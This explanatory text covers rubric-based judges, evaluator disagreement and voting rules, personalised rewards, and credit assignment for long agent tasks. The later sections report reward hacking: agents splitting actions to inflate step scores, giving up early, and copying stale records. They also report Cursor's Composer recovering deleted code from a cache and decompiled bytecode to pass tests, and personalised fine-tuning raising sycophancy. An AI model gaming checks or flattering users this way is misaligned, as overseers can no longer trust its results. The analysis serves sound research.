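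A poor rubric can make a model a less accurate judge than it would be with no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 300 pairs of responses from the hard part of RM-Bench. It was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a developer who didn't already know which response was preferred couldn't expect to pick such good rubrics.

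Their remedy teaches the judge to reject misleading rubrics and needs only preference pairs.

1. For each pair, a language model writes 16 rubrics.
2. The same model judges the pair without a rubric and then with each one. Its margin is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right response minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the wrong one.
3. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than before. The method keeps the strongest example of each.
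4. The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful example. The judge learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it gives its verdict.
5. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

Suppose the judge gives the careful headache answer a 60% chance of being better, for a margin of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A rubric with a criterion about daily ibuprofen raises the chance to 90% and the margin to 2.2, so it is helpful. A rubric that counts possible causes lowers the chance to 20% and the margin to −1.4, so it is misleading. OpenRubrics' filter checks only whether the verdict is right, while this test also checks whether the rubric made the judge more certain of it.

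With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks. An ordinary judge, trained on the same pairs without rubrics, averaged 74.7%, or 78.4% when given rubrics from a model four times larger. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary judge, but it still led by about two points when the ordinary judge used the same number of tokens on repeated votes. With a weaker base model, Tulu3-8B, C2 reached only 58.3%, far below the 70.4% reached with the larger model's rubrics. A weak model can't reliably distinguish good rubrics from bad ones, so its developer would do better to get rubrics from elsewhere.

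### Writing a criterion that a judge can mark

A usable criterion states one requirement that a judge can check from the response alone. RubricBench's annotators followed this rule when they wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks per prompt. They included requirements that the prompt only implied, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people.

| Draft criterion | Problem | Usable version |
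|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate information about ibuprofen | The judge has to know which facts are right | Says that taking ibuprofen every day can cause stomach bleeding |
| Asks about fever and explains when to see a doctor | A response that does only one has no clear mark | Two separate criteria |
| Shows appropriate concern | Two doctors could reasonably disagree | Names at least one symptom that needs same-day care |
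| Does not fail to mention a stiff neck | The judge may misread the double negative | Asks whether the user has a stiff neck |

In a mathematics example from Shan and Shao, a judge given the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" has to solve the problem itself, while a judge given "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48" can look for that answer and derivation. The second criterion is useful only if 144 is correct, so specific criteria need more careful checking than vague ones.

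A criterion can also be specific about the wrong thing. Another user in RubricBench asked for code to translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, so it penalised the honest response. A criterion should state what the user needs and specify a method only when it matters.

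Adding up scores also lets a response make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting others. Gunjal and colleagues publish a rubric for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The full correction works out at 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too fast can do harm. The safe dose accounts for five of the rubric's 23 points. A response that used the right formula and the right patient data but recommended all 780 units could still earn eight points for those two criteria. A developer can prevent this by giving a score of zero to any response that fails the safe-dose criterion. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest separating hard constraints from soft ones, because judges tend to make trade-offs with both. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required,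 but still chose it for its better explanation.

The health developer can test its criteria before training on them. Two doctors separately mark the same 20 responses, one criterion at a time. If they often disagree about a criterion, it needs rewording or splitting. If the judge model disagrees with both doctors, the criterion probably relies on knowledge that the judge lacks. If every response passes, the criterion can't affect which responses training favours, though the developer may want to keep it in case a later version of the assistant fails it.

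### Is quality more than a checklist?

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read and change them. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, contrasts them with reward models, whose standard of quality is hidden in their parameters. Suppose the assistant starts giving ten warnings in every answer. A developer using a scalar reward model has to collect new preference pairs and retrain it, while one using a rubric can edit the criterion that rewards warnings and regrade the same responses that afternoon. A doctor who has never trained a model can also read a criterion and object to it.

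Separate marks also show weaknesses that an average would hide. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Rubrics also work for questions with no answer key, like the headache one, as long as somebody can say what a good answer must do.

Critics object that a response can satisfy every criterion and still be bad. An answer that gives the warning about a stiff neck in its first sentence earns the same mark as one that puts it after eight paragraphs about dehydration. The developer can add criteria for position, length and tone, but evaluators recognise more faults than anyone can list in advance. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no checks may miss fine differences in creative writing. In one of their cases, both responses met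 every criterion, and the judge had to invent another to choose between them. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge gave an overall rating with the rubric as a guide, which also suggests that adding up the marks loses information. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to exploit the wording of the criteria.

The objection is weaker when rubrics supply only part of the reward. Even in creative writing, criteria seem to help. On a benchmark of writing preferences that none of the judges had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, compared with 59.8% for an RM-R1 model of similar size. Shan and Shao report that the developers of Step-Audio-R1.5, a speech model, use rubrics for required content and staying in character, and ordinary preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. Similarly, the health developer could have doctors write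 criteria for what the model has to ask, warn about and avoid, while a scalar reward model trained on comparisons would score whether a worried person could read the answer easily.

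## What to do when evaluators disagree

Two doctors can agree that a model must ask a user with a headache about a stiff neck, but disagree about how to word the answer. One wants a blunt warning in the first sentence, while the other thinks a frightened user will take in more after some reassurance. A rubric can record what both require, but the developer can't use it to decide which style to train. How the developer should handle the disagreement depends on why the evaluators disagree.

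| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired doctor clicks the wrong answer | Better labels, with some pairs shown twice |
| Ambiguous request | "Is this dose OK?" could mean one tablet or a day's total | A clearer prompt, or an assistant that asks |
| Different knowledge | Only one doctor knows about a drug interaction | A specialist's label, or shared evidence |
| Different taste | One doctor likes short answers, the other detailed ones | Letting the answer vary with the user |
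| Different values | Doctors differ on giving a frank risk estimate to someone who hasn't asked for one | An open decision about the rule |

Better labeling helps reduce disagreement caused by carelessness or gaps in knowledge. Evaluators who differ in taste or values would disagree even if they were perfectly careful and well informed.

### How often people disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Evaluators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict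 and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, while formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. About a fifth of the disputes in each sample involved a request that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively.

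Assigning these causes is partly guesswork, since two answers can differ in length without that being why evaluators disagree. The "errors" category also mixes carelessness with ignorance, because some evaluators miss a mistake that others notice. It would probably be larger for medical questions than for the general requests in these datasets.

People also disagree with themselves. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models, then both rated and ranked them. The two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. The health developer should therefore show each doctor some pairs twice before concluding that a disagreement between doctors reflects taste.

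A clarifying question is often the best response to an ambiguous request, but a judge model may mark it down. *Diverging Preferences* reports a test in which a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked which one the user meant.

### How one score hides a minority

Suppose 60% of evaluators always prefer style A, the blunt warning, and 40% always prefer style B, the gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which gives

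r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A policy that simply maximises this reward gives A every time, because any positive gap makes A the better choice.

The KL penalty softens this, but usually not by much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If the starting model writes each style half the time and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so fewer than 2% of users get B. The policy would reproduce the 60/40 split only if β were 1.

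The score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. The gap would be the same 0.41 if every evaluator were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time.

If 60% of users prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, an assistant that always writes A gives users their preferred style 60% of the time. Choosing randomly in the same proportions would lower that to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. To do better than 60%, the assistant has to find out which users prefer B.

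Following the majority's preference loses more when the minority has more at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it, and including it is worth 20 points to each of the 20% who do. Leaving it out gives an average benefit of 0.8, and including it gives 4. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the ratio of the best possible average to the one achieved, which is 5 in this example.

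### Majority labels and predicted distributions

Developers often collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three evaluators drawn at random from the 60/40 population, the majority picks A 64.8% of the time, which raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.61. With hundreds of evaluators, it would pick A almost every time. Majority voting is useful if the votes for B were mistakes, but if they were sincere, it removes the minority's preference from the data.

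Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Diverging Preferences* trained Bradley-Terry models on every label and on one label per pair, and both kinds predicted about as clear a winner on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. When a random disputed pair was compared with a random agreed one, the models rated the disputed pair as more doubtful 44–49% of the time, while guessing would score 50%.

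A distributional reward model predicts the spread of people's judgments as well as their average. Zhang and colleagues built one as follows.

1. For each response, the model outputs a mean reward and a variance.
2. The difference between two responses' rewards then also has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.
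3. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the evaluators' actual ones.

Suppose the average difference between the blunt and gentle answers is 0.4. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 54% ties, 42% for the blunt answer and 4% for the gentle one. If it is 2, the model predicts 19% ties, 48% for the blunt answer and 33% for the gentle one, which shows the developer that evaluators are really split.

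This model picked the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary ones. It scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2 at recognising disputes, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to use alone to decide which cases need a doctor.

A developer can also train on the low end of the reward distribution instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with HH-RLHF, where some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their cautious reward model was much less likely to give the higher score to an answer that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. For the health assistant, this approach would lower the reward for an answer that most doctors like but a few consider dangerous. But using the same rule for tone would let a few easily annoyed evaluators overrule everyone else.

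### Choosing a voting rule

Fitting one score to conflicting preferences amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of evaluators who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on majority labels follows the Copeland rule instead, ranking responses by how many alternatives each one beats in a majority vote.

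The two rules can produce different winners. Suppose the developer adds response C, a clumsier version of the gentle answer B. The 60% now rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 2 |
| B, gentle | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 1 |
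| C, clumsy copy of B | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% | 0 |

A scored higher than B until C was added, and now B scores higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which often produce one answer in many wordings. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

Evaluators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked C above B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win again. Paid doctors have little reason to do this, but a campaign group rating a public chatbot might do it.

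Researchers have proposed ways to choose the rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that each implement a different voting rule. Nash learning trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences without needing a single score, so it can handle cycles, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the 60/40 case, it would still always choose A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a population-proportional rule, which gives minorities a share of the outcome but leads back to the 52% problem if the assistant can't tell users apart.

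No rule for combining evaluators' preferences has every desirable property, so choosing one means deciding what counts as fair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that Bradley-Terry training can fail even the very modest requirement of ranking one response above another when every evaluator prefers the first. The proof applies when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features.

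### Whom to ask, and what to show them

A voting rule can reflect only the preferences of the people the developer asks. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses, and the dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others.

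The researchers also simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative groups, groups of white participants chose models that did better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, which a developer that checked only the average would have missed.

Evaluators also can't express a preference for something they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as secular and traditional ones. Their preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. For example, when a user mentions a loss, some people want an answer that affirms their faith, but they can't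 show that preference if they're given four secular answers to compare.

To fix this, the team had one model write four responses together and told it to represent diverse values. These sets included a traditional response 60% of the time, up from 15% when models wrote each response separately. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons on the value they were trained towards, while models fine-tuned on ordinary sets scored close to chance. A judge model supplied both the training labels and the verdicts, so the test shows that varied responses make preferences easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether people liked the resulting models.

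The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions split on a single prompt.

### Rewards that depend on the user

A personalised reward model takes the user as a third input and computes r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y). Learning a separate model for each person would take too many labels, so the usual approach shares most of what it learns across users. The method that *PRISM-X* tested learns a set of patterns common to all users and a short list of weights for each person. It combines the patterns using those weights to produce ten artificial tokens, which it places before the prompt. New users get a generic mixture until they give feedback. The tested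 method trained the language model directly on preference pairs, but a reward model can use the same kind of input.

*PRISM-X* invited the PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each model's first response was the favourite.

| Model | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all participants' ratings, with weights for each person | 31.8% |
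| Fine-tuned on all participants' ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group. After whole conversations, people rated the personalised model an average of only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on pooled ratings. The prompted models wrote shorter responses, which explains much of their poor result. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with larger models.

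*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human evaluators rated both highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the responses that avoided the list scored slightly lower on all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a reward model picked the response that followed the list.

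| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |

These models were given neither the list nor any information about the user, so their scores mainly show how much general ideas of quality overlap with personal wishes. Gemini's lead is also hard to interpret because it judged its own writing. Ma and colleagues got a more informative result when they added the user's past questions. Accuracy fell because ordinary reward models hadn't learned to use such a history. When another model turned the history into a short rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level.

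The case for personalised rewards is strongest for matters of taste. A nurse and a frightened parent need different explanations of the same headache, but training on a single score pushes the model towards one style for both. However, a reward fitted to one person's approval may favour responses that tell them they are right. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning raised sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses. That figure comes from comparing both fine-tuned models with the two that weren't fine-tuned, so it doesn't show that personalisation adds to the flattery caused by ordinary preference training.

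Personalisation also requires personal data. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. The health developer could ask users whether they want short or detailed answers without needing their medical history.

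Language models predict individual users' preferences poorly, though using them in place of users would avoid collecting ratings. Given a participant's profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o identified their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Public input and limits on what users can change

Settling disagreements about values often requires a rule that applies to everyone, and developers have begun asking the public to help write such rules. In 2023, for its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on a constitution based on the results. In 2025, for its collective alignment project, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from different countries to judge responses to contested questions. It compared their views with its Model Spec,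 the public document that describes how its models should behave, and revised some passages.

Writing principles down reveals disagreements before training begins, but the developer still chooses who participates, what they are asked and which suggestions to adopt. A principle that most people support can also be too vague to settle a hard case. Nearly everyone would agree that the assistant should be honest and kind, but the assistant can't work out from that principle whether to give a frightened user the odds of a brain tumour.

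Developers also limit how far a user's preferences can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec separates rules that no user can override, such as those against helping to cause serious harm, from defaults that users can change, such as tone. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, likewise don't recommend deploying models trained solely towards one set of values.

The health developer could let users choose the length, reading level and bluntness of their answers, but not whether a dose is correct or a warning about meningitis appears. Responses that failed a safety criterion would still score zero, so the user's preferences would affect only how the rest are ranked. A user who likes short answers would get the warning in one sentence, and a user who wants to hear that two weeks of ibuprofen is harmless would still be corrected.

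## Feedback on long tasks carried out by agents

A doctor can read everything the health assistant says about a headache in a minute or two. Suppose the developer now gives the assistant tools, and a user who takes several medicines asks it to collect prescriptions from three pharmacy websites, check them for interactions and book a review with a doctor. The job takes 400 clicks, searches and messages over two hours, and it ends with a one-page list of medicines and an appointment. A language model that works like this, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, is called an agent.

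The developer can still ask a doctor whether the list is right, but that gives one judgment for 400 actions. Working out which actions made the list right or wrong is called the credit assignment problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the problem arises because in most tasks the agent gets a single reward at the end.

### One score for 400 actions

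Suppose the list is right, so the run earns a reward of 1, and the average for its group is 0.5. Group relative policy optimisation then reinforces every action in the run equally. If ten of the 400 actions were mistakes that the agent later corrected, it reinforces those too. In a failed run of the same length with ten mistakes, it penalises the 390 good actions along with the mistakes.

These errors average out slowly over many runs, because harmful actions turn up more often in failures. If a bad habit lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, the developer needs roughly 800 runs with the habit and 800 without it to distinguish its effect from luck. At two hours per run, that takes about 3,200 hours of agent time for a single habit.

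Having doctors read the runs instead is impractical. At 30 seconds per action, a doctor would need 200 minutes to read one run, which would cost about $770, as much as 33 comparisons of headache answers.

An agent can also get a good result by a bad method. It might find an old hospital letter, copy the list of medicines from it and never open the pharmacy websites. If the prescriptions happen to be unchanged, a doctor who checks only the list will approve it, and training on that approval will make copying more likely.

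### Scoring every step

An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is right, while a process reward model predicts whether each step is right, given the steps before it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known early process reward model for mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For labelling, the team mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current reward model, since each contained a mistake the model had missed. In a simulated test, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The reward model then learned to predict the label at the end of each step, so it could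 score a whole solution in one pass.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.18. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well in mathematics (77.6% of problems solved, compared with 78.2%). The choice would matter more for agents, because 400 flawless actions at 0.99 each multiply to only 0.018, which ranks them below the ten-step solution with an obvious mistake.

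The reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with the same solutions for both, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. The model trained on step labels again did better. However, they used these rewards only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

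Developers can replace the human labels with automatic rollouts, in which the model finishes the task many times from a given point. If six of eight attempts succeed from just before action 201 and only two of eight from just after it, action 201 probably did harm. Testing every action this way would take thousands of runs. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error and would cut 400 checks to about nine. But binary search assumes that a run can't recover from a mistake, and agents often recover from theirs.

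Rollouts also measure how likely the run is to succeed after an action, not whether the action was right. Copying the old letter might be wrong and still raise the chance of a correct list. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single agent action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from what happens later. They also need to restore the environment to the same state before each attempt, which is easy for a mathematics problem but impossible once the agent has emailed a real pharmacy.

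### Why step scores work better for choosing than for training

Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions when reliable step labels exist. Their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes produce better models and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in them. For example, if the developer adds up the scores, an agent can raise its total by splitting one useful search into five trivial ones.

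*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than their training problems, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

Some newer methods therefore try to get step-level feedback from the final result. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to reason about each step before predicting whether the solution is right, and rewards it only for the prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes a correct prediction more likely, so the judge gets better at checking without step labels. This depends on bad steps leading to bad results, so it wouldn't teach the judge to object to the copied letter. *TRACE* (2026) divides credit among an agent's tool calls while keeping the final check as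 the main reward, and reports faster learning on long search tasks.

### Wrong steps in successful runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a final score would mislabel an agent's steps. It contains 1,000 runs by five models on tasks such as web research and customer service. People labelled 8,509 steps as useful (+1), reasonable but unproductive (0) or wrong (−1). Between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the type of task, and 26–64% of the steps in failed runs were useful.

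The team then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the human labels, but it correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The team examined two strong models closely and found that they labeled too many steps useful and often couldn't tell harmless exploration from a mistake. The runs averaged fewer than 16 steps, so a run of 400 actions would probably be much harder to judge.

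The smallest of the five agents succeeded least often, but a fairly high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on hard tasks. Rewarding agents for their share of correct steps would therefore train them to give up early.

Step labels did help to choose among eight attempts at a research question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as a reasoning judge, using the labels to choose among the runs that the judge predicted were successful raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2%. With Gemini, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, in which case the gains would be four questions with DeepSeek and one with Gemini.

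Researchers also disagree about how to score the consequences of a mistake. If the health agent opens the wrong person's record at action 50 and never notices, Fan and colleagues would mark every later action that depends on that record as wrong. A team at Microsoft, whose judge is described below, avoids penalising later work for an earlier error. The first rule makes sense when choosing which run to use, because everything built on the wrong record is useless. In training, though, it would discourage up to 350 actions that may have been competent.

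### Composer 2.5 and the hint at the faulty turn

Cursor, the code editor company, uses a different method to correct a single mistaken action, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. The only account of this method is the company's own, *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). It says that one run of Cursor's coding agent can cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final reward barely reflects such a small mistake.

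1. Cursor picks the turn where the agent could have done better and writes a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools.
2. It inserts the hint into the text the model had at that point and recalculates the probabilities of the next tokens. The model with the hint is the teacher.
3. The same model without the hint is the student. For that turn only, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using a KL loss.
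4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole run continues alongside this.

Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6 and a valid one 0.3, while the teacher gives the missing tool 0.05 and the valid one 0.85. The KL divergence between them is about 1.2, and training reduces it towards zero. The model then tends to pick the valid tool without the hint. This signal is much more precise than one reward for the whole run, but it works only if the hint is right and the model can act on it.

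Cursor says it used hints for many behaviours, from coding style to how the model communicates. It doesn't explain how it finds the faulty turns, and it gives no comparison with a model trained without the hints. The claim that the hints improved Composer is therefore plausible but untested in public. The technique is separate from Cursor's five-hour cycle of learning from users.

The same post describes how Composer found shortcuts in synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the agent to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. The agent once found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Test results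 alone couldn't reveal either shortcut. Cursor found them with monitoring agents but doesn't say how many shortcuts those agents missed.

### Judges that read the record

A judge model can read far more of a run than a doctor has time to, but it still has to find the few moments that matter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that use websites.

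1. It writes a rubric from the task alone, before it receives the run, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It marks the rubric with and without the screenshots. Differences between the two can expose claims that the evidence doesn't support.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.
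5. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no for whether the user got what they wanted.

If a pharmacy's website is down, the health agent can earn full marks for its work even though the user gets no list. If the agent buys an unwanted vitamin subscription, it loses some marks for its work and almost certainly fails on the result.

Rosset and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 106 runs that an outside company had annotated.

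| Judge | Language model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures among the 140 runs that the team used to develop it, so the 8% is the fairer figure.

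Accepting failures is especially damaging when most runs fail. Suppose 200 of the health agent's 1,000 runs succeed. With the first judge's error rates from the table, the developer would reward 176 successes and 480 failures, so 73% of the rewarded runs would be failures. With the Universal Verifier's error rates, the developer would reward 138 successes and 64 failures, so 32% would be failures. That is much better, but training would still reinforce many mistakes.

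The evidence is weaker than the team suggests when it says its verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. When annotators judged the runs without seeing the verifier's verdict, Cohen's kappa between them and the verifier was only 0.39. It rose to 0.63 after they read the verifier's reasoning. Nearly all who changed their minds switched from success to failure, perhaps because the verifier had found something they had missed or because they deferred to it.

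Comparing two long runs is also difficult. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by agents with tools. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, picked the better run 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which do very well on chat benchmarks, scored about 66%. Beyond 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than chance. They tended to reward unnecessary tool calls, repeated attempts at a command that had just failed, and plans that ignored a user's change of mind. A panel of language models supplied most of the labels. Two people also compared a sample of pairs, but the published agreement figures measure how often they agreed with each other, not with the panel.

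### Judges that inspect the environment

A recording of the agent's work may not contain the evidence a judge needs. If the agent says it saved the list of medicines, a judge with access to the computer can open the file to check. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests this kind of judge by repeating the agent's actions in a fresh environment and letting the judge investigate from there. This suits simulated computers, but a developer can't book a real appointment again just to check the first booking.

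Automatic tests of the final state make mistakes too. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, and found no failures among the runs the scripts accepted. Among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 successes and the other found 35. The scripts had often rejected these runs because the agent completed the task in a way the script didn't recognise. Training on such scripts would discourage valid methods that the scripts' programmers hadn't expected.

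Human judgment isn't a perfect standard for these tasks either. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 278 deliberately difficult computer tasks with about 5,000 labelled steps. A human expert who judged whole runs reached 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall, so about a fifth of the expert's positive verdicts conflicted with the reference labels. Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so the benchmark scores judges on how well they find those errors rather than on overall accuracy.

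### Late feedback, costly review and rewards for method

Some of the most useful feedback arrives after the developer has trained several new versions of the agent. For example, the user's doctor may not discover a missing medicine until the review three weeks later. The developer can still use the case to test future versions, but it is weak evidence of how often the current version makes the same mistake. When each run takes two hours, the developer must wait that long even for feedback that comes as soon as the run ends.

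Review is cheaper if doctors read only the final list and the 20 actions that a judge model rates most suspicious. At 30 seconds per action, reading those actions costs about $38 instead of $770. But judge models often miss the first error even in short runs, so doctors also need to read some randomly chosen stretches. Better aids for reviewers would help, but none of these studies shows that they make a two-hour run easy to judge.

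Rewarding the method as well as the result is even harder, because people disagree about what counts as good work. On Rosset and colleagues' outside set, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.53–0.57 on whether the user's goal was met, but only 0.36–0.45 on whether the agent had worked well. The developer can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance on a few actions the agent must take. For example, a program could check the log and give no reward unless the agent opened all three pharmacy records, even if the list is right. That would stop the agent from copying the old letter, but a doctor would still have to judge whether it read the records properly.

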